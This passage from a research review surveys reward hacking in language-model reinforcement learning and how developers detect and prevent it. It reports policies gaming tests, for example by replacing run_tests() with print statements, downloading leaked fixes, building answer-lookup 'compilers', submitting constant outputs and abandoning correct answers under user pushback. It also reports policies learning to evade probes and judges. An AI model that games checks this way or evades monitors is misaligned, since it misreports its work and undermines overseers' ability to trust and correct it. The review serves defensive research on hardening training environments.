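where R is the reward model's score and γ sets how strict the gate is. Suppose two answers both score 0.9, the Auditor gives the first A = 0.89 and the second A = 0.21, and γ is 2. The first then earns 0.71 and the second 0.04. These values of A are the averages that the Auditor gave to genuine and exploitative answers with similarly high scores, which the reward model alone couldn't distinguish.

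They tested the method on three forms of hacking: giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, writing overlong summaries, and gaming visible tests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The third column is for a policy trained on a reward model that the researchers had retrained on the Hacker's answers:

| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
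|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Summary length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Summary's overlap with a reference | 22.8 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| Games the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Passes hidden tests on the first try | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor did better than retraining the reward model on the same attacks, and the policy kept nearly all the benefits of training. The result was weakest for test gaming, where the rate fell by two-thirds but was still almost five times the rate before training. GPT-4 classified which programs counted as gaming.

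The Auditor's reported accuracy is less clear. Beigi and colleagues say that it misclassified about 4% to 9% of genuine and exploitative answers, and that its average AUC (the chance that it ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit) was 0.82. Error rates that low imply an AUC of at least 0.85 for every task, so the two results probably come from different test sets, and the Auditor may be less accurate on the harder one.

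An Auditor also works best on the kind of hacking it trained on. The one trained on flattery reduced test gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while the one trained on test gaming reduced it to 19.6%. Developers therefore need a Hacker that finds the relevant exploits first. They also need access to the reward model's internals, so they can't use this method when the reward comes from a test suite or another company's model.

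### Penalising or dropping suspicious answers

*Steering RL Training* compared two simpler ways to use a detector, or monitor. A penalty subtracts 3 points from any answer the monitor flags, while screening removes flagged answers from the training step. The monitor was either the true label, the true label with random errors, a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's activations) or another language model acting as a judge.

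The researchers planted the loophole in the LeetCode environment so that they would know exactly which answers were hacks. They didn't tell the policy that it could replace run_tests(), but the prompt mentioned the function's name. Each condition had three runs of 200 steps:

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Result with penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 100% | About 0% hacks after training | 0.9% hacks |
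| True label with errors | 90% | 15% hacks on average, from one run that failed | Less effective than the penalty |
| Probe | 80% with the penalty | 0% hacks | One run failed |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | About 50% | No run above 20% hacks | Two of three runs failed |

With the true label, both methods left the policy better at programming than one trained without the loophole. This surprised the researchers, who couldn't explain it. Less accurate monitors hurt honest performance because they also punished or removed good answers. At the same monitor accuracy, screening reduced honest performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than penalties did, but hacking emerged more often.

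Screening has two weaknesses. The policy sometimes wrote a correct program and replaced the test function anyway, and even a perfect monitor kept those answers, so the behavior persisted. An inaccurate monitor can also remove most of a batch, which gives the few remaining hacks a large influence on the next update.

The penalty of 3 points lowers the reward for a caught hack from 3.5 to 0.5, the same as for a failure. As in the audit calculation, hacking has a higher average reward than failing unless the monitor catches every hack. At 90% accuracy, the average reward for a hack is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. A penalty of 4 points would lower this to −0.1, but it would also take more reward from wrongly flagged answers.

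The researchers also tried a prompt that told the policy to focus only on passing the tests, or even to exploit loopholes, and removed it after training. A similar prompt limited misalignment in Jose and Stastny's experiment. Here the prompt gave modest protection against hacking, and results varied widely between runs.

Readers who ran the published code got different results. One reported that the environment worked and produced hacking, but had used some answers from a policy that already hacked to speed up the test. Another found almost no hacking even with no countermeasure in place, and the public discussion ended without an explanation. The published code had also lacked the training data at first. Li and colleagues later got hacking with the same code and data, so the effect appears to be real, and the failed attempt probably resulted from a problem with that particular setup.

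A larger follow-up changes the conclusion about monitors more than the replication trouble does. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used the same kind of loophole, with ten seeds per condition and 400 training steps. Hacking emerged in most runs that used a simple penalty from a probe or a judge. Policies trained with the penalty also programmed about as well as the untrained model, and far worse than a policy trained without the loophole.

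The two experiments used probes trained on different data. In the first, the researchers trained the probe on hacks from the same environment, including the planted loophole. In the follow-up, Wong and colleagues trained the standard probe on data from other settings. When they also trained a probe on hacks from their own environment, it suppressed hacking. So a probe seems to work well when developers already have examples of the exploit, which they wouldn't have for an exploit nobody has seen.

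A policy trained against a detector may learn to avoid detection. Wong and colleagues saw this with both probes and judges, and also found ways to reduce it. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would hold up. A simulated monitor with 70% accuracy and purely random errors matched or beat real monitors that were at least as accurate, presumably because random errors have no pattern for a policy to learn. More capable judges also held up better. For example, a policy solved 19.4% of test problems when trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7% with the weaker Qwen3 235B as the judge.

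Holding back a second judge to catch exploits may help less than it seems. After a policy was trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy on the policy's answers fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers.

When probes were used for screening rather than for penalties, the policy's activations didn't shift away from what the probe could recognise, although some runs still hacked in ways the probe had missed from the start. Another researcher has suggested that the shift happens mainly because training on hacks makes the model treat them as less deceptive, even without pressure to fool the probe. Fine-tuning a fresh model on the hacking answers, with no probe involved, produced about the same shift. If that explanation is right, keeping hacks out of the training data would also protect the probe.

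Light penalties didn't stop hacking, but with a double-weight penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

Wong and colleagues also found that policies hacked less often when trained on easier problems. On their hardest set, where the untrained policy solved 20% of problems, every run without a monitor ended in hacking. On an easier set, where it solved 49%, only 60% of runs did, and hacking started about 70 steps later. The reason may be that honest attempts earn less reward on harder problems. With a 90% accurate monitor that also wrongly flags 10% of honest answers, an honest attempt earns about 0.2 + 3s, where s is the policy's chance of solving the problem. This exceeds the 0.8 earned by hacking only if s is above 20%, so the incentive to hack is strongest on the problems the policy is least likely to solve.

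They then applied these lessons to two other environments, using lower flagging thresholds, easier tasks, stronger judges, and, for probes, screening instead of penalties. In a medical chat task, where the policy could earn part of the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the improved monitors cut hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The probe version lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge version did not lower it. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the policy learned to invent facts. The judge reduced this by 86 points, but the probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the hacks in the data used to build it, but only about 30% of those the policy came up with during training.

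## Whether audits find flaws before trained policies do

An audit finds a flaw before the policy does if the developers know about the flaw when training starts. The comparison also depends on how many attempts each makes, and a policy usually makes far more than an auditor. It depends too on what happens after a repair, because closing a known exploit achieves little if the policy then finds another that nobody knew about.

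Two companies' accounts of audits around large training runs seem to conflict. Xiaomi ran an attacking agent before training and found exploits that its policies had not used in earlier runs. General Reasoning checked its training environments before launch, then had to fix many flaws that came to light during training, according to *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026).

### Xiaomi's hack agent

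Bug-fixing tasks leak answers easily. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that developers usually build them from bugs that a public project has already fixed. The workspace's version history still contains the fix unless the developers prepare the workspace carefully.

Xiaomi's early policies also found fixes outside the workspace. In one task, the policy installed a newer release of the testing tool pytest and read its source code. In others, it downloaded a file from the astronomy library Astropy on GitHub or copied the whole current version of the plotting library Matplotlib. Xiaomi responded by removing build logs, leftover patches and compiled files, cutting the version history at the task's starting point, and restricting network access.

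A hack agent then attacked the cleaned environments. Xiaomi gave it examples of exploits from earlier experiments, and it checked for those while searching for new ones. It found many exploits that had not appeared in training and that the cleaning had missed. The developers fixed them and ran the agent again, which exposed further weaknesses. They repeated this until the agent could no longer exploit any of the environments.

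The audit found flaws before the policy did, but examples from earlier policies had guided its search. Xiaomi doesn't say which model served as the hack agent, how many attempts it made per environment, or how many exploits it found. It plots the share of hackable environments in each cleanup round but doesn't state the values in the text. The clean final round shows only that this agent found nothing more in the attempts it made.

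Zarov and colleagues provide some outside evidence on how thorough the cleaning was. In 519 of the 2,698 open MiMo coding tasks they used (19%), the finished implementation was still on the main branch of the repository. They don't say whether the hack agent had screened these tasks, and the public tasks may have been prepared differently from the ones in Xiaomi's own run. If the agent did screen them, it missed a leak that checking the repository's branches would probably have revealed.

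Xiaomi warns that the policy may still discover shortcuts the agent missed, so its developers audited rollouts regularly during training and used the findings to clean the environments further. The grading agent that compares attempts on most coding tasks also set the reward of each confirmed hack to zero. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass, and one of the four copied a leaked fix. GRPO would otherwise give the copied fix a weight of +0.75, the same as an honest pass. Setting its reward to zero lowers the group average from 0.25 to about 0.19, so the copied fix gets −0.19 and the honest passes get +0.81.

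Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of logged rollouts throughout training for both of Xiaomi's models, but with about 25,000 rollouts per step, 2% would be 500. The figure also leaves out hacks the grader missed. The rule for zeroing a reward covers attempts that relied on an outside or leaked answer, so a program written to recognise the tests may only have received a lower quality ranking.

Model judges can be poor at this work. Rajan cites a study in which a language model identified malicious patches with only 55.4% accuracy. Xiaomi's grader can inspect the repository and run tests, so it may do much better, but the company gives no error rate.

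The low share also doesn't show how much the hack agent helped, because Xiaomi reports no run that leaves out one of its measures against hacking. Before reinforcement learning, it had trained the model on corrected examples of the model's own hacking, and the cleaning and the zeroed rewards should also have reduced hacking.

Xiaomi also does not give the cost of the hack agent. Reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million. Grading took 12.7% of that, or about $330,000, most of which probably went to comparing the quality of solutions.

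### 305 fixes during one training run

Zarov and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others, and the whole team shares one reward. The training used 147 environments, from building software to trading. Because the agents have full administrator rights inside their workspace, the researchers assumed that a team could rewrite almost any file in it.

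Every one to three days during the run, they audited between about 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts with four kinds of checks:

- Run-wide invariants are conditions that every rollout must meet, whatever the task. For example, a rollout can't have two final results, and its reward must be a finite number.
- Health rates measure how many rollouts an environment loses to crashes. If a crash returns a reward of 0, the policy learns to avoid whatever it was doing at the time, even if the work was good.
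- Signatures are suspicious patterns in commands and outputs, such as reading the grader's files, looking up later versions of the project or downloading from code-hosting sites.
- Score checks look for many rollouts with exactly the same score. The researchers also rebuilt the submissions from the three best rollouts in each environment and examined what they did.

The score checks don't require anyone to guess the exploit in advance. In one environment, the team has to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language for web browsers. Of 225 rollouts, 53 scored exactly 28.74 points. A program that prints "error" for every input earns that score, which was 75% of the best honest result.

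One task was to write a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible test cases for one function required it to fail. A driver in which that function always fails earned about 80% of each of the three top scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. The best honest driver scored 0.37.

Over the run, Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Many of these had nothing to do with reward hacking. The table shows all six categories of reward hack and two of the others. The categories overlap:

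| Problem | Environments with at least one fix |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages reveal the answer, rubric or names of hidden tests | 60 |
| Crashes and other failures end the rollout | 49 |
| Wrong grading or broken tasks | 34 |
| A constant answer earns much of the score | 16 |
| A program that should be written from scratch calls an existing tool | 15 |
| The policy can recover the solution from the workspace or network | 14 |
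| The reward has a flawed design, such as more points for more tool calls | 11 |
| The submission contains a table of stored answers | 2 |

Zarov and colleagues conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", because rollouts were the first sign of many of these problems. They compare the policy with code review, where somebody reads the environment's source. They don't mention an attacking agent in describing the audits, and they don't report how many flaws the checks before launch caught. The run is therefore good evidence that a policy finds flaws that reviewers miss, but it can't show whether an agent like Xiaomi's would have found them.

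Some of the flaws would have been easy to find before training. A developer could have checked that an empty program, a program that always fails and a program that always gives the same answer each scored about zero. Zarov and colleagues now use such tests.

Other flaws are harder to see in the code. In one task, teams had to write a database server in Rust, and the grader was meant to run it in a restricted sandbox. The sandbox software failed when run with administrator rights, so the grader silently ran the program without it. One team submitted a Rust program that only launched a Python server. A reviewer would have seen the sandbox code, but only a test run would have shown that the sandbox never started.

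### A blocked download and a table of answers

The version history in the OpenSWE bug-fixing tasks contained the official fixes, so Zarov and colleagues removed all history after each task's starting point. In a later audit, 24 of 66 rollouts downloaded the project or the official fix from GitHub instead. Those 24 rollouts had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other 42. They earned about 87% of all the reward in the sample, so training on these 66 rollouts would mostly have reinforced downloading.

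The researchers describe this as the hack moving to a new route. They don't say how many rollouts had used GitHub before the repair, so some may have been using it all along. Removing the history left the GitHub route open, and rollouts that used it got more than ten times as much reward as those without a download.

Many tasks need the network to install software, so Zarov and colleagues did not turn it off. They put the rules in a proxy outside the workspace, which allows or denies each request by its address, path and type. The rules become stricter after the setup phase and before the agent's first command. Even trusted software sources can leak answers. The public server for Go packages offers later versions of the project that the policy is supposed to repair, both under the project's own name and in copies under other names. The researchers had to block these before allowing general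 access to the server.

In a second example, the environment required a team to build a C compiler. The workspace contained the test programs and the standard compiler gcc, which the team's compiler needed for its last steps. A team could therefore run gcc on every test program, store the outputs in a table, and submit a "compiler" that only looks up answers.

The developers had expected this and graded each submission on altered copies of the test programs, but the alterations only renamed variables and changed the spacing. One agent replaced every name with a placeholder and removed comments and spacing before looking up a program in its table, so "int total = 3;" and "int x = 3;" became the same entry. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest submission.

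Zarov and colleagues then made alterations that this trick does not undo, such as writing a number in a different notation or adding unnecessary brackets. These raised the table's failure rate from 0% to 98.6%. An agent could presumably learn to undo these changes too, and the researchers consider generating new programs for each submission the only complete fix. In general, they recommend protecting the property that matters, here that the submission really compiles programs, instead of blocking one trick at a time.

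Repairs don't always lead models to hack in other ways. Thaman's four restrictions together nearly eliminated exploits, but the models were not being trained on the restricted tasks, so they had no chance to learn new exploits by being rewarded for them.

### Why the two companies' results differ

The two accounts are compatible, because an attacking agent might be better at finding flaws than a policy that is itself better than a reviewer. Xiaomi compared an attacking agent with earlier policies, and Zarov and colleagues compared their policy with human or automated review of the code.

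Both companies also report on their own work, and neither counts exploits that nobody noticed. A policy that exploits a flaw just earns the reward, so somebody has to recognise the exploit in the rollout. When a company says that a policy found a flaw, it therefore means that the policy used the flaw and an audit of the rollouts caught it. An environment with an unnoticed exploit would look the same as one without flaws.

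The auditor's strength also matters, since Sonnet 5.5 hacked more than twice as many of Rajan's tasks as Sonnet 4 did. Zeng and colleagues showed that a weaker auditor can still harden tasks against a stronger model, but their auditor could read the verifier's source code. Zarov and colleagues' policy also had an advantage because up to nine agents worked together on each task.

Other developers have also struggled to keep up with flaws. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites an August 2026 post in which Anthropic said that hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. *Maco-RL* describes leaks that its researchers closed only after models had used them in early training and evaluation.

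### Telling a model to look for exploits

An auditor can compensate for having fewer attempts because developers can tell it to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows how much this can matter. Its test set has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has a verifier with a known weakness, and a secure verifier then checks whether the solution is genuine. The problem descriptions contain hints that could in principle let a model work out the exploit.

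Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained on these problems, learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The gap between the two verifiers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself, and part of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the weak verifier missed.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned larger models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%.

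Telling a model like Qwen to look for exploits can therefore reveal at least seven times as many as watching its normal behaviour. The advantage is small for GPT-OSS because it hacks nearly as often without being asked. Even when told to look, both models missed about two-thirds of the exploits.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Two Qwen models trained with a prompt that described the loophole used it almost every time. Without the description at test time, the hacking almost disappeared. A model that rarely hacks under normal prompts may therefore still be able to.

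The number of attempts needed follows from how often an exploit turns up. If it appears with probability p per attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p:

| Share of attempts that use the exploit | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the instruction to cheat raises the share of attempts that exploit the flaw from 0.01% to 5%, then 59 audit attempts are as likely to find it as about 30,000 ordinary rollouts. That is slightly more rollouts than Xiaomi uses in one training step. If the instruction raises the share to only 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 attempts for the same chance, and few audits would make that many on a single task.

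A policy's many attempts help it most in finding exploits that work on many tasks. At 25,000 rollouts per step, an exploit that turns up once in 10,000 attempts, whatever the task, has a 92% chance of appearing in the first step. If the exploit works on only one task, the policy gets 16 attempts at it each time that task comes up, so the chance of finding it is 0.16% each time. An audit that makes a hundred attempts at every task may well find more of these narrow exploits than training does, but they do less harm because the policy can't use them on other tasks.

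### How hacking develops during training

A policy also changes how it hacks as it trains, so an audit of the starting policy can be misleading. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode programming problems. The models could rewrite the function that runs the tests, but the prompt never mentioned this as something to exploit.

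In roughly the first ten steps, many rollouts tried to rewrite the tests. Most attempts failed because the new tests still made real comparisons, which the models' own programs couldn't pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. They then went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced them with print statements that can't fail, and hacking soon dominated. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds.

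An audit that counted only successful hacks would have found few at the start, and at step 20 it might have suggested that the problem had gone away. Counting failed attempts would have given an earlier warning. In *Steering RL Training*, by contrast, the starting policy hardly ever tried to hack, and hacking appeared only after 80 to 100 steps.

Wu and Tang attribute the return to hacking to a shortage of reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama still returned to hacking. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step, both models returned to hacking sooner. So whether a known flaw does damage may depend on how hard the tasks are, which an audit of the verifier alone won't reveal.

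### Predicting which exploit comes first

Developers with a list of known flaws still have to decide which to fix first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept empty answers, like the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Before training, the researchers measured two rates for each of 14 such patterns and multiplied them:

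exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. It uses pattern A in 3% of them, and the judge accepts A 60% of the time, so A earns about 4.6 rewards per step. It uses pattern B in only 1%, but the judge accepts B 90% of the time, so B earns about 2.3. The policy should exploit A first, even though B fools the judge more often.

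In the main experiment, exploitation took hold in 12 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. An auditor who attacked the judge without also sampling the policy would have named the wrong exploit in half of those runs. Measuring how often the policy used each pattern took 4,000 answers, about 5% as many as one training run.

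Lyu and colleagues also tested what happens after a repair by making the reward reject one pattern in each of four runs. In two runs, they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first in the original run, and it exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later. This is better evidence for displaced hacks than the OpenSWE case, because each run had an otherwise identical run without the repair. In three of the four runs, the first exploited pattern was the one predicted before training.

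Exposure doesn't predict which pattern takes over after the first has spread, and the method covers only patterns that somebody has already listed. The starting model used these patterns so rarely that no exploitation developed within 300 steps, and the researchers had to fine-tune it on planted examples first. All of the exploitation was on hard problems, which fits Wu and Tang's explanation.

Deng and colleagues tried to predict when hacking would become dominant, rather than which hack would dominate. They define onset as the first step at which half of the rollouts are hacks. A higher hacking rate in the starting policy didn't always mean an earlier onset. Using more rollouts per problem made onset earlier, and so did starting with easy problems, perhaps because the hard ones were then grouped together later.

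One simulator uses a few completed training runs to learn how reward for a behaviour on one problem changes behaviour on others. Fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, it predicted when reward hacking would begin in a model with 4 billion parameters and new training settings. Its prediction of the typical onset was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs with those settings. But the simulator needs earlier runs in the same environment and a working detector for the hack. Developers can use it to estimate how long they have until a known exploit spreads, but not to predict which new exploits a policy might discover.

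### A contest on known loopholes

No published experiment appears to compare a deliberate attacker with an ordinary policy in training, given the same flaws and the same number of attempts. The closest is *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), which used legal and institutional rules instead of code. It rebuilt 32 sets of real rules as they stood before authorities closed known loopholes. Under one set, a traveller can save money by booking a connecting flight and leaving at the stopover.

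Qwen3-30B proposed strategies, and a second model simulated the outcome and gave a score. Another set of 20 cases contained planted loopholes, and a third moved those 20 into fictional worlds. The researchers compared reinforcement learning with three ways of searching that leave the model unchanged, all with the same number of attempts. The table shows the share of known loopholes that each method found:

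| Method | Historical rules | Planted loopholes | Planted loopholes, fictional setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large batch of attempts | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting that adds a rule against each exploit found | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolving prompts | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Training won by 7.5 points on the historical rules, but it roughly tied with evolving prompts on the planted loopholes and lost to two methods in the fictional settings. Liu and colleagues suggest that realistic rules have several interacting weaknesses, so there is more for training to find after the first loophole is closed. The historical loopholes were also public, so the model may have read about some of them.

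All four methods asked the model only to score well, without telling it to look for loopholes. When the researchers asked for loopholes directly, the model often refused. The experiment therefore compares training with repeated sampling, and an attacker willing to look for loopholes might have done better than either. The model that matched strategies to loopholes agreed with people on 93 of 100 checked cases.

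The training runs also added a new rule after each successful exploit, but the policies often got around its wording while keeping the same trick. On five sets of rules, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The scores stopped rising early, but the policies kept finding new loopholes until the end.

Developers could also train the auditor. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained only on the historical rules later found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than policies trained directly on those cases. That figure is for the best saved version, so it may be somewhat inflated. *PROBE* (2026) trained auditors with 4 billion parameters to make a tool-using agent break its rules. The best of them exposed violations of 12 out of 20 rules, compared with 7 for an untrained auditor with 30 billion parameters and 1 for random probing.

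One trained auditor in *PROBE* produced the most violations, 1,914 per 100 conversations, but covered only 11 of the 20 rules. Rewarding an auditor for successful attacks can teach it to repeat the same attack, so the number of hacks an audit collects is a poor measure of how many different flaws it found.

### An experiment that could decide it

A fair comparison of audits and trained policies needs environments whose flaws the researchers know in advance and can detect without a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to build them. Text games such as Wordle run inside a simulated file system that contains planted exploits, including a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the game's source code. A program records whenever the model reads the file or triggers the bug.

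Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on four types of exploit without training them. Each trajectory consisted of three games. On average, the models used the planted bug in 35% of trajectories and the hidden solution in 13%. GPT-5.4 never read the solution file but used the bug in 28% of trajectories. Most models also hacked more when the game was harder. A contest would therefore need several types of exploit and levels of difficulty.

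One group of researchers would plant the exploits and keep the list secret. A second group would start from a single model and use it in four ways, with the same number of attempts each time:

- as an attacker told to cheat, which sees only the task
- as an attacker told to cheat, which can also read the verifier
- as an attacker trained to find as many different exploits as possible
- as an ordinary policy trained on the reward, with no instruction to cheat

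The researchers would record how many attempts the auditor and the ordinary policy each needed to find each exploit. They should also record when an exploit first appears in more than, say, 1% of the ordinary policy's rollouts, because an exploit the policy finds once and never repeats does little harm. A separate test with a stronger attacker and a fixed dollar budget would be closer to what companies do.

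Next, the researchers would close the exploits that the attackers found, check that honest solutions still pass, and train a new policy from the same starting point. Suppose they planted 1,000 exploits, the attackers found 600, and the first policy used 300. If the attackers had found 250 of those 300, the audit caught 83% of the policy's exploits before the policy used them.

The new policy could still use the 50 exploits that the audit missed. If it used 120 exploits, at least 70 would be ones that the first policy hadn't used. Some of these might be due to chance, since two policies can find different exploits in the same environments. The researchers would need to train several policies without repairs to see how much the exploits normally differ from one policy to another.

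Planted exploits cover only some of what can go wrong, because somebody had to think of them. In EleutherAI's training runs, for example, many apparent hacks were really gaps in the tests. Using a strict verifier alongside the planted exploits would catch some of the flaws that nobody intended.

The compute needed to compare audits with trained policies depends mostly on the size of the model. Lyu and colleagues used about 242 GPU hours for their whole study with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 for 325 runs with models of up to 4 billion parameters. A university group could afford a comparison on that scale, but small models may miss exploits that a larger policy would find.
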